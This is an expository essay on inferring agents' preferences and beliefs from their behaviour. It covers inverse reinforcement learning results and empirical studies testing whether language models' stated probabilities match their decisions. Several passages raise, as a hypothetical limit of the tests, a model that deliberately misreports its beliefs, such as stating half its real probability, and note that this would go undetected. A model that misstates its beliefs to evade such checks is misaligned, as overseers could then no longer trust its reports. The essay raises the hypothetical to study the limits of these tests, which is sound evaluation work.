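Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the problem in a general form. Their setting is inverse reinforcement learning, a field of machine learning that tries to work out an agent's goals from its actions. They use four definitions:

- A policy π specifies what the agent does in every situation.
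- A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1.
- A planner p turns any reward function into a policy. It includes the agent's decision rule, its biases and any false beliefs.
- A planner and a reward function are compatible with π if p(R) = π.

The observer in this setting already knows the agent's whole policy π, so watching the agent for longer would add no information. Every reward function is still compatible with π, because the observer can pair any reward function with a planner that produces π whatever the reward.

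Suppose a man takes an umbrella whenever rain is forecast, except on Mondays, and otherwise leaves it at home. Most people would say that he wants to stay dry and is forgetful on Mondays. The table compares this account with four others that imply the same behaviour.

| Account | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To stay dry without carrying an umbrella needlessly | Takes the best action, but forgets on Mondays |
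| Fully rational | Reward 1 for whatever he in fact does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | Reward −1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | Reward 0 for everything | Follows the same routine whatever the rewards |
| Ordinary account reversed | The opposite of what the ordinary account ascribes to him | Treats every reward as a penalty and every penalty as a reward, and forgets on Mondays |

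How a friend should help him depends on which account is correct. On the ordinary account, the friend should remind him about the umbrella on wet Mondays. On the fully rational account, that reminder would be a nuisance. On the anti-rational account, the friend should get him to do the opposite of what he usually does, which means taking the umbrella on Mondays and dry days and leaving it at home on all other wet days.

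Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much regret this ignorance could cause. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent could have had and the reward it gets. Whatever a helper does, some reward function compatible with the man's behaviour gives the helper at least half of the greatest possible regret.

### Does simplicity favour the right account?

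Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. To make this precise, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that generates its planner and reward function. Their argument has four premises:

1. No compatible account can be much simpler than the policy, because applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy.
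2. A few extra lines of code turn a program for the policy into the fully rational, anti-rational or indifferent account.
3. Reversing an account changes its complexity very little.
4. A reasonable account of a person contains a great deal of information that is not in the policy.

The first two premises imply that the three strange accounts are about as simple as any account can be. Given the third, simplicity also hardly distinguishes what someone wants from the opposite. If the fourth is also true, the reasonable account is much more complex than the strange ones, and an observer who looks for simplicity will reject the reasonable account.

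The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second and third depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the ordinary account of the man with the umbrella is a single symbol and every other account is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a reasonable language should be able to express "take the action with the highest reward" or "reverse the sign" briefly. Their reply is convincing because anyone designing the special language would already need to know the right account.

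Counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem. It penalizes the fully rational account, which has to run the whole policy once for every action it considers, but the indifferent account runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three strange accounts, but an observer could split the complexity more evenly by using the indifferent account in some situations and the fully rational one in others. The reversed account also meets this requirement whenever the original does, because each of its parts is about as complex as before.

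The fourth premise has the weakest support, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it only as a conjecture. They point out that a reasonable account must specify every bias exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy already specifies what each person would pay after seeing any digits, so the account only has to add how much of each price to count as a mistake.

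Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this too requires many arbitrary decisions, because judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. They add that thinkers have searched for thousands of years without finding a simple theory of human rationality. These points are good evidence that people have no simple, shared standard for sorting mistakes from values, but they don't show that the truth about a particular person is complex. If the man's brain works out his actions from a wish to stay dry and a faulty memory, the shortest program for his policy might do the same, and the ordinary account would then be as simple as any other.

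Even then, simplicity would favour the ordinary account over the reversed one only by the length of the code that changes the signs. Observers who judge probability by program length usually halve the probability for each extra bit, so ten bits would make the reversed account 1,024 times less likely. But a different reasonable programming language could change the size of that gap or reverse it. The first three premises therefore show that simplicity is an unreliable guide to what someone wants, even if the fourth is false.

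### Assumptions and evidence about the planner

People do infer each other's wishes, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

A single assumption may not be enough. Assuming that the man usually does what is best for him excludes the anti-rational account but not the fully rational one, in which he always does. The observer could also assume that the man cares only about getting wet and carrying an umbrella, whatever the day. He then can't prefer to get wet on Mondays, so leaving the umbrella at home must be a mistake. This second assumption resembles the assumption that a consequence has the same utility in every state, and it could be false in the same way. For example, he might want his hands free on Mondays.

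Another approach is to study how the agent behaves when the observer already knows what it wants. The observer might offer the man $100 for each wet day on which he brings an umbrella. If he still forgets on Mondays, the fault is probably in his planner, and the observer can allow for it when interpreting his other choices. This assumes that he wants the money and that his memory works the same way when no money is at stake. The first assumption is much safer than most, but the second may fail because a large prize could make him more careful. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the rewards in separate steps, and reported significant practical difficulties.

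The observer may also be able to examine how the agent reaches its decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want to win his money and think, based on the odds, that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. The two explanations give her opposite values and opposite beliefs, so they predict the same action.

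If Alice were a computer program, her code might settle the question. One program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and match the bet if it was above one half. The other would estimate the chance from Bob's behaviour and match the bet if it was below one half. This works only if the quantities in the code mean what their names suggest, and nobody has labelled the corresponding quantities in a human brain. An observer could also wait for a hand in which Alice knows Bob's cards, but would then have to assume that she still wants the same thing and pursues it sensibly.

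### Ambiguity that more environments can remove

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) assume that the agent acts optimally and ask which remaining ambiguities an experimenter could remove. In their theory, an environment determines where each action leads. They call an ambiguity experimental if observing the agent in other environments would resolve it, and representational if nothing would.

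Their example of experimental ambiguity is an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a location x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a location y that lies on some of the shortest paths. By moving the walls, the experimenter can make x harder to reach than y. Suppose the agent goes to y once x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If it discounts rewards by 20% per step, a reward seven steps later is worth only 0.8⁷, or about 21%, as much, so the reward at y must be at least about 21% of the reward at x.

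An experimenter who could design any environment would need only about 21 environments to measure the values of 100 locations to within 1/128 of the full scale. The agent first chooses between pairs of locations until the experimenter has found the best and the worst. Then, at every other location, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. Repeatedly halving the range of possible odds gives the value of each location, just as it gave the utility of $45. Few environments are needed because the agent can make these choices at many locations within each one.

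Amin and Singh's representational ambiguity includes the choice of a zero and a unit for rewards, which is harmless because it does not affect behaviour. It also includes the possibility that the agent cares about nothing, since any behaviour would then be optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem combines the worst features of both kinds of ambiguity.

| Source of ambiguity | Can more environments remove it? | Does it affect what would help the agent? |
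|---|---|---|
| Zero and unit of the reward scale | No | No |
| Too few environments | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown planner | Not in general | Yes |

An observer who assumes that the planner takes a particular form can rule out some planners by observing the agent in more environments. But an account and its reversal make the same predictions in every environment.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

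Economists have a parallel theory, called dynamic discrete choice, for inferring people's preferences from decisions over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that the two have arrived at nearly the same mathematics, including softmax choice. The fields often explain the randomness in people's choices differently. Economists usually suppose that each person responds optimally to something the observer can't see, while some machine learning methods treat the same choices as errors. If someone takes the act with the lower estimated value 10% of the time, the observer can't tell from this frequency alone whether they made a mistake or had a passing reason.

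The observer needs further assumptions because there are more unknowns than observed numbers. With ten situations and two possible actions in each, the agent's choice frequencies give the observer ten numbers. From these, the observer would have to infer 180 numbers describing the agent's beliefs about which situation will follow each action, as well as 20 rewards and a discount factor.

Observers usually reduce the unknowns by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the actual frequencies. They can then estimate the beliefs from records of what happened, without using the choices. Some recent methods never estimate these frequencies explicitly, but Rawat and Rust warn that these methods still rely on the same assumption. If the agent's beliefs are wrong, the observer will attribute the resulting choices to the agent's rewards.

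Even if the agent's beliefs are accurate, its choices don't identify its rewards. An observer can always fit softmax choices perfectly by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. Similarly, an observer can explain what the man does with his umbrella by assuming that he is rewarded for doing it.

A less obvious alternative moves a reward from one step to another. Suppose studying gives a student a reward of −2 and always leads to a diploma, which lets her take a job with a reward of 10 at the next step. If she discounts future rewards by 10% per step, studying is worth −2 + 0.9 · 10 = 7 to her. An observer could instead assign a reward of 7 to studying, 0 to taking the job, and −10 to turning it down. This describes her current behaviour equally well. But if only one student in ten now gets a diploma, studying is worth −2 + 0.9 · 0.1 · 10 =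 −1.1 under the first description, which predicts that she won't study, and still 7 under the second, which predicts that she will.

To choose between such descriptions, economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in each situation. One study of people who read fiction in instalments set the reward for giving up the story at zero. If economists also know the agent's beliefs and discount factor, the choice frequencies determine all the other rewards. But if the assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits the observed choices perfectly, and its predictions may fail only when circumstances change.

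When the observer knows the rewards, the same reasoning can identify beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer from where players served how they thought each direction affected their chances. They argued that distorted beliefs explained the servers' poor choices. Rawat and Rust say there is still little work on how to tell distorted beliefs from an inability to work out the best action.

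### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

Any simple model of human behaviour will be partly wrong, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work this out for the three models most researchers use. In the first, the agent always takes an optimal action. In the second, it makes softmax choices based on what each action would be worth if it acted optimally afterwards. In the third, it values unpredictability as well as reward, and it plans with its own future randomness in mind. Such an agent might take a direct train instead of a slightly faster route on which a missed connection would cause a long delay.

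Under all three models, many reward functions fit the agent's behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that this is harmless if the observer uses the inferred rewards only in the environment where they observed the agent. In a new environment, as with the student, the inferred rewards may fail.

They also find that the models are robust to some kinds of error but very sensitive to others. Even a mild mistake about the discount factor, or about where actions lead, can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards. For example, suppose an agent discounts by 5% per step and is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 169 after 100 steps. An observer who thinks it discounts by 1% will conclude that the later reward is worth only 2.7.

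The sensitivity to where actions lead is a serious problem for rational expectations. If the agent is mistaken about the effects of its actions, an observer who assumes it is right introduces this kind of error into the model. Adding random mistakes to the model doesn't solve the problem, because people's mistakes are often systematic. If the man leaves his umbrella at home every wet Monday, an observer who allows only for occasional random lapses will eventually conclude that he prefers to get wet on Mondays.

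### What uncertain decisions reveal

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that it can be easier to learn what people value from decisions they make under uncertainty than from decisions in which they know all the facts. The paper studies inverse decision theory, in which an observer watches someone make yes-or-no decisions and infers how bad they consider each type of mistake.

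Suppose a doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be her loss from treating a patient who isn't having one, and 1 − c her loss from failing to treat a patient who is. If a patient's chance of a heart attack is q, her expected loss is (1 − q) · c if she treats and q · (1 − c) if she doesn't. Treating is at least as good whenever q ≥ c, so the observer can infer c from the chance at which she begins to treat.

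If every diagnosis were certain, she would treat all the patients with heart attacks and nobody else, whatever her value of c, so we couldn't learn from any number of her decisions how she weighs one mistake against the other. The most informative patients are those whose chance of having a heart attack is close to her threshold. If the patients' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are only a tenth as common, the same guarantee requires 738 decisions.

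Uncertain decisions can reveal c even if the doctor does not use all the evidence. Suppose she considers only blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best decisions she can from them. An observer who knows this can calculate each patient's chance from those two measurements alone and find c as before. An observer who doesn't know which evidence she uses may still be able to identify c under some further conditions, but needs to see many more decisions. If the observer assumes only that her decisions are nearly as good as possible, without specifying how they fall short, even unlimited data will not determine c exactly.

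Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor minimises expected loss and that both she and the observer know how the evidence relates to heart attacks. Without these assumptions, her threshold no longer determines her values. The three doctors in the table all treat a patient whenever the true chance is at least 0.2.

| Doctor's belief when the true chance is q | Decision rule | Cost c of needless treatment |
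|---|---|---|
| q | Lowest expected loss | 0.2 |
| Twice q, up to certainty | Lowest expected loss | 0.4 |
| Anything from q − 0.1 to q + 0.1, within 0 and 1 | Lowest worst-case expected loss | 0.25 |

The first two doctors behave the same way but have different beliefs and values, much as Ann and Ben do. The third also follows a different decision rule. To tell them apart, the observer could present cases with a stated chance of a heart attack. If the doctors accept the stated chances, they will start treating at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25 respectively.

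## Separating a language model's beliefs from its values

An observer couldn't tell from the decisions of the three doctors in the last section how they differed in beliefs, values or decision rules. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer written prompts, provides another kind of evidence. In one conversation, the observer can ask it for the probability that a patient is ill, and in another, for a decision about the same patient. If the second conversation starts afresh, neither answer can influence the other. The observer can also repeat both questions as often as they like. This evidence helps only if the probability the model states is also the belief behind its decisions.

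### Bets against stated beliefs

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, compared seven models' stated probabilities with their bets on 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. They measured each model's beliefs in two ways, by asking for a probability and by asking "true or false?" and calculating how likely the model was to answer "true". They then showed each model the market's odds, gave it an imaginary $100, and told it to maximise either its expected winnings or the expected logarithm of its wealth.

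Since the prompt sets the utility function, each stated probability implies a particular bet. Suppose the market probability of an event is 0.454 and the model states 0.554. To maximise its expected winnings, the model should bet the whole $100 on the event. To maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth, it should bet a fraction (0.554 − 0.454)/(1 − 0.454) of its money, or about $18.30. If it had stated a probability below 0.454, it should have bet against the event.

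Every model bet at most 79% of the time on the side that its stated probability favoured, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side in most cases. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than not betting would have been. When the event was a fair coin landing heads and the market probability was 0.25 or 0.75, every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain these errors.

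The results are less clear evidence that models act against their beliefs. The betting prompt told the model to form its own estimate of the probability, and this second estimate may have differed from the first. If the first estimate was close to the market's, a small random change could reverse the bet, and Pal and colleagues counted such a reversal the same as a blatant contradiction. Random changes can't fully explain the results, because the models mostly chose the same side under both goals. But the sample prompt for the Metaculus questions contains a worked example of a bet on "Yes" and none on "No", whereas the coin prompt has one of each. A model that tended to copy the example would also choose the same side under both goals.

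The other models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All are well behind the best models of late 2026.

### Two tests that assume no utility

Pal and colleagues had to assume that the models adopted the goals in the prompt. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) proposes two tests of a stated probability, both of which work whatever the model's goals are.

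They used four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. For each task, they sampled 200 cases and gave each case to the models five times. In one conversation, a model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

The first test is whether the decision carries information about the patient that the stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of heart disease and diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 0.3 is all it believes about each patient, the disease should be about as common among those 40 as among the other 60. If half of the 40 have the disease but only a sixth of the 60 do, the model's decisions reflect information about the patients that its stated probabilities don't.

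The observer doesn't need to know how the model weighs different errors. Those weights may affect how many of the 100 patients it diagnoses, but they are the same for every patient, so they can't explain why it would pick out the sick ones. The test assumes that the model's values depend only on its decision and whether the patient is ill. If they could also depend on the patient's other details, the observer could explain any decision as a preference for making that decision about that patient, much as the fully rational account explained the man with the umbrella.

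The second test asks whether choices shift systematically as the stated probability rises. Let q_a(p) be how often the model chooses act a when it states a probability p, and let d_a be the utility of that act if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is well. For a model whose choices respond to expected utility, the sum

Σ q_a(p) · d_a

over the three acts should rise with p. The observer sorts the cases into five groups by stated probability, then searches for any values of d that make the sum rise from each group to the next. If no values work, no utility function can reconcile the model's choices with its stated probabilities.

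For example, suppose that in one group a model rules out the disease 80% of the time, defers 15% and diagnoses it 5%. In the next group the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. If d is 0 for ruling out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing, the sum rises from 0.125 to 0.65.

Neither test requires the model to always choose the best act. Yamin and colleagues allow for a wide class of agents whose choices respond imperfectly to expected utility, including softmax agents. They prove that a model passes both tests exactly when the same data would be produced by some agent in essentially this class whose beliefs are the stated probabilities.

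But agents with other beliefs could produce those data too. A model that always stated half of its real probability would pass whenever an honest one did, because halving leaves the patients in the same groups and the same order. A model that diagnosed the disease less often as its stated probability rose would also pass, since the search for d can treat it as an agent that wants to be wrong. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting.

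The tests covered DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two settings, which differ in how much it reasons before answering. The table's second column gives the average reduction in error when the observer predicts who is ill from both the probability and the decision, rather than from the probability alone. The third column counts the tasks in which choices clearly shifted with belief.

| Model | Reduction in prediction error (95% interval) | Clear shift with belief |
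|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 2 of 4 tasks |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 2 of 4 |

A statistical version of the first test rejected the stated probability as a full summary in all 16 combinations of model and task. Yamin and colleagues stress that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. They are small on average, but not for heart disease, where knowing the decision reduced the error by 10% to 22% for every model. A small reduction can also occur because a model makes the same decision about everyone, which leaves its decisions uninformative. On the second test, only Llama's choices about fever clearly violated the condition. The other six combinations without a clear shift were consistent with choices that sometimes stay the same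 as belief rises.

A model could fail the first test because it doesn't report everything it believes, or only because its reports are noisy. Suppose its belief is 0.2 for one patient and 0.4 for another, and it sometimes states 0.3 for both. Its decisions would then help to tell the two patients apart, even though its reports differ from its beliefs only through noise. The stated probabilities typically varied by about 0.1 when the researchers repeated a question.

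### Estimating the cost of errors

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (May 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues took a model's stated probability as its belief and used it to estimate what the model values. They studied the same models and medical tasks, and assumed that a model's loss has this form.

| Decision | Loss if the patient is ill | Loss if the patient is well |
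|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the condition | 0 | c_FP |
| Rule it out | c_FN | 0 |
| Defer | c_defer | c_defer |

FP stands for a false positive and FN for a false negative. If the model's probability of illness is p, its expected loss is (1 − p) · c_FP for diagnosing, p · c_FN for ruling out and c_defer for deferring. The researchers assumed that each model chose by a softmax rule and found the costs that best fitted its decisions. The costs are given as ratios to c_FP because the choices don't determine their overall scale.

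Suppose a model usually rules out the disease below a probability of 0.125, diagnoses it above 0.5 and defers in between. At 0.5, diagnosing and deferring must be equally good, so c_defer = 0.5 · c_FP. At 0.125, ruling out and deferring must be equally good, so 0.125 · c_FN = 0.5 · c_FP, which means a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm under the model's values.

The researchers then calculated how often each model's decision had the lowest expected loss, using both the costs estimated from its decisions and the costs it said it would use when asked. The last column gives this figure for new decisions, which the model made with its earlier stated probability in the prompt, and uses newly estimated costs.

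| Model | Reported costs | Estimated costs | Estimated costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The estimated costs have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the decisions, but the gap is still large for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1. Every model tended to exaggerate how much worse it treated a missed illness than a false alarm. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general raised Llama's score to 60.4% but lowered DeepSeek's to 32.4%.

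A high score does not show that a model weighs errors carefully. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, and a very low penalty for deferring is enough to explain that. It's also doubtful that the models were comparing penalties when they deferred. In the decision prompt that Yamin and colleagues published in February, the model defers by answering "No" when asked whether it can make a decision. A model might answer "No" because it treats the decision as a doctor's to make, and "Yes" once the prompt supplies a probability.

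This might explain the most puzzling result, which is that the models deferred much less when the prompt repeated a probability, as if they had become more averse to deferring. If a model already acts on a probability, repeating it in the prompt should change nothing.

Yamin and colleagues also tried to steer the models by specifying the costs in the prompt. The estimated ratios usually moved towards the requested ones, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up close to the target, though its ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases. With minimal reasoning, they did so in 25% of cases. DeepSeek-R1's ratios were the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

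Steering can also test whether beliefs and values are separate in these models. If they are, a prompt about costs should change only the costs, and a prompt that supplies the true probability should change only the belief. The researchers used these assumptions to predict how much each prompt would reduce the model's losses. For prompts about costs, the predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of 0.56. For prompts that supplied probabilities, the correlation was −0.26, so the assumption failed for those prompts.

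When they re-estimated the costs from the decisions made after each prompt, the correlations rose to 0.91 and 0.75. We should expect some improvement, because the new costs come from the same decisions whose effects they are meant to predict. But the negative correlation is good evidence that, for these models, we can't assume costs estimated under one prompt hold under another.

### When the stated probability is the belief

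The estimates of the model's values depend on its stated probability being its belief. Suppose the model in the example always states twice the probability it acts on. It then changes its decision when the probability it acts on reaches 0.0625 and 0.25, instead of 0.125 and 0.5. The same calculation then implies that the model considers a missed illness 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Its decisions and stated probabilities are the same as before, so neither of the February tests would reveal the difference.

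Yamin and colleagues checked how sensitive their estimates were to random errors in the stated probabilities. Noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%, and averaging five answers to the same question changed the ratios by less than 2%. Asking for the probability in a prompt that also specified costs gave similar results. These checks make it unlikely that random misreporting explains the results, but they don't rule out that a model consistently states probabilities that are too high or too low.

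*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), a September study of nine models, provides better evidence on consistent distortion. Smolin and Wilder treat a model's belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1. The model's stated probability varies randomly around z, and the chance of each decision rises with z. If this is a good description, an observer who estimates z from some of the model's answers should be able to predict the rest.

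Smolin and Wilder gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked 16 separate questions, three about probability and 13 about decisions. With the most capable models, they could predict which of two cases would get the higher answer to a question with 80% to 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, a single stated probability provided more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

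Many of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In the first version, the model should act if the probability of an event is at least 20%. In the second, acting is a bet that wins four points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. In the third, wrongly failing to act is four times as bad as wrongly acting. For an agent that maximises expected points, all three imply the same threshold, since 4p ≥ 1 − p exactly when p ≥ 0.2.

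This design can reveal a distortion that the February tests would miss. If a model states twice its real probability but follows the instruction, it will start to act when its stated probability reaches 40% instead of 20%. Of the three models that Smolin and Wilder examine in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, had thresholds close to the instructed ones. Qwen3 32B's were further away, and Gemma 3 4B's further still. A model could in principle distort its reports and its use of instructions in ways that cancel out, but it's simpler to suppose that GPT-5.6 Terra uses the same scale for both.

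In May, Yamin and colleagues took a model's beliefs as known and estimated its costs. Smolin and Wilder instead set the costs themselves, so they could check the model's beliefs but learned little about the costs it would choose without instructions.

Smolin and Wilder's bets are also relevant to the findings of Pal and colleagues. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act in an equivalent decision without one, which might reflect risk aversion. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models, which suggests that newer models would do better on Pal and colleagues' test. The results do not establish this, because Smolin and Wilder used different questions and showed no market odds.

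Another difficulty for the premise is that a model may not have a single belief about a case. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five separate times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A probability and a decision from separate conversations may therefore reflect different beliefs. A model could fail the first February test for this reason even if it was consistent within each conversation. Asking both questions in one conversation would avoid this, but the model might then adjust its second answer to match the first.

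Stated probabilities can also break the rules of probability. One rule is that a model's probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of its probabilities for the patient as a man and as a woman, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. Yamin and colleagues tested this rule in February by withholding various details about patients. The language models usually violated it by much more than a statistical model trained on the patient data did. Pal and colleagues compared models' revised probabilities of diabetes with those implied by Bayes' rule and the models' own earlier answers. The typical gap was about 0.24 for the most consistent model and 0.5 for the least. As Yamin and colleagues point out, an agent can sincerely hold and act on incoherent beliefs. If it does, its stated probabilities may predict its decisions well even though no single probability distribution describes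 all its beliefs.

None of these studies covers the most capable models of October 2026. The newest models they include are GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, both in Smolin and Wilder's sample. Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models were more consistent, so the figures for GPT-5 and older models probably understate what current models can do.

### Beliefs and utilities from choices alone

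In July, Helzner's *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) took a different approach that does not ask the language model for probabilities. Helzner estimates how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility by fitting a softmax model to choices from menus of any size. The main quantity of interest is the sensitivity, which he measures with utilities scaled from 0 for the worst consequence to 1 for the best.

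To estimate beliefs, Helzner describes each option by a list of numerical features and fits a formula that turns these features into probabilities of the possible consequences. He estimates the utilities of the consequences at the same time. But the choices depend on these probabilities and utilities only through each option's expected utility. Suppose there are three consequences, with utilities 0, v and 1. If the agent thinks an option leads to them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and v is 0.4, the option's expected utility is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the agent thinks the probabilities are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.45, and v is 0.2. The agent may think the best consequence is more likely or may like the middle consequence more, and we can't tell which from a choice involving this option.

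Choices between many different options reduce this freedom, because one formula and one set of utilities have to fit them all. Helzner found that realistic amounts of data still left beliefs and utilities poorly determined. In 50 simulations with known answers, his 90% intervals for sensitivity contained the true value 45 times, as expected, but the intervals for beliefs and utilities were wide. A standard check that tests one quantity at a time did not reveal this problem, because wide intervals can still contain the true value as often as they should.

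Adding lotteries with known chances solves the problem in principle, since their expected utilities do not depend on the agent's beliefs. The observer can then work out the sensitivity and v from choice frequencies, as in the earlier softmax example. Helzner proves that this works if there are at least as many lotteries as consequences and the lotteries are varied enough. His design, which had 15 lotteries over three consequences, met this condition.

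But when Helzner replaced some of the uncertain choices with lotteries and kept the total number of choices the same, the interval for the utilities narrowed by less than 1%. Noise probably explains much of the gap between this result and the proof, which assumes the observer knows the exact choice frequencies. In practice, learning those frequencies takes a great many choices. In Helzner's basic simulations, the median sensitivity is 1, and an agent with that sensitivity takes the best consequence over the worst only 73% of the time. It takes the better of two options that differ by 0.1 in utility about 52% of the time, so each choice gives very little information about its utilities. Lotteries chosen to be as informative as possible might help more, but Helzner leaves these for future work.

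Helzner then applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. In one task the models sorted insurance claims, and in the other they chose between bets on urns like Ellsberg's. Nobody had a list of correct decisions for the insurance claims, which is one reason to measure consistency instead of accuracy. He varied each model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, and estimated whether the model's sensitivity changed. He found an effect in two of the four combinations of model and task. The results for the other two were inconclusive, so temperature may still have had an effect there. He presents this work as an illustration of the method and does not rank the models by how rational they are.

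### Why the method cannot detect ambiguity aversion

Helzner points out that his model can't use the urn task to test for ambiguity aversion. The model assumes that the agent values each option by its expected utility under a single probability. If a language model preferred bets with known chances, the fit could treat some of its choices as mistakes, which would lower the estimated sensitivity, or it could assign a lower chance of winning to the bets with unknown chances. The second is possible because Helzner's model estimates the chances for each option from that option's features and doesn't require the chances of opposite bets to add up to one. In either case, the observer wouldn't see that the agent was avoiding ambiguity.

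The method could in principle use other rules that give each option a single value. Helzner thinks it would be fairly easy to replace expected utility with the smooth model. Maxmin would be harder, because the slope of an act's value changes abruptly when a different probability becomes the worst case, and the usual fitting algorithms need smooth functions. An observer could smooth out these changes, but would then have difficulty separating the amount of smoothing from the agent's sensitivity.

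Levi's rule falls outside the framework because under it two permissible acts may be incomparable instead of equally good. Suppose that, in the earlier example with two weather bets and a lottery offering a 0.4 chance of $100, an agent follows E-admissibility and picks at random among the permissible acts. It takes the lottery half the time when the only alternative is the bet on rain, but never when the bet on dry weather is also available. In a softmax model, adding a third option can't change how often the agent takes the lottery relative to the bet on rain, so no values for the three acts can reproduce this pattern, however many choices are collected.

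## What pairwise tests show about a language model's values and attitude to ambiguity

In the medical studies, a language model decided what to do about one patient at a time. Other researchers ask models to choose between descriptions of the world, such as a fall in global poverty or the gift of a kayak, and treat the choices as evidence of the models' own values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes how earlier work gave models questionnaires written for people, including political compass tests and personality inventories. The results changed with the prompt's language, the question order and the answer format, so researchers turned to forced choices between two options.

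### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a set of 500 short descriptions, ranging from "You receive $10" to an asteroid devastating the Earth.

There are 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers asked each model about only some of them. They began with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted utilities to the answers. They then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. In most experiments they asked each question ten times.

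The fit uses a random utility model. Each time the language model considers an outcome x, the utility of x is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is then

Pr(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. This resembles softmax choice, except that the randomness can be greater for some outcomes than for others. Suppose the two variances add up to 1 for every pair. If a model chooses x over y 84% of the time and y over z 84% of the time, the means of x and z are two units apart, and the model should choose x over z about 98% of the time.

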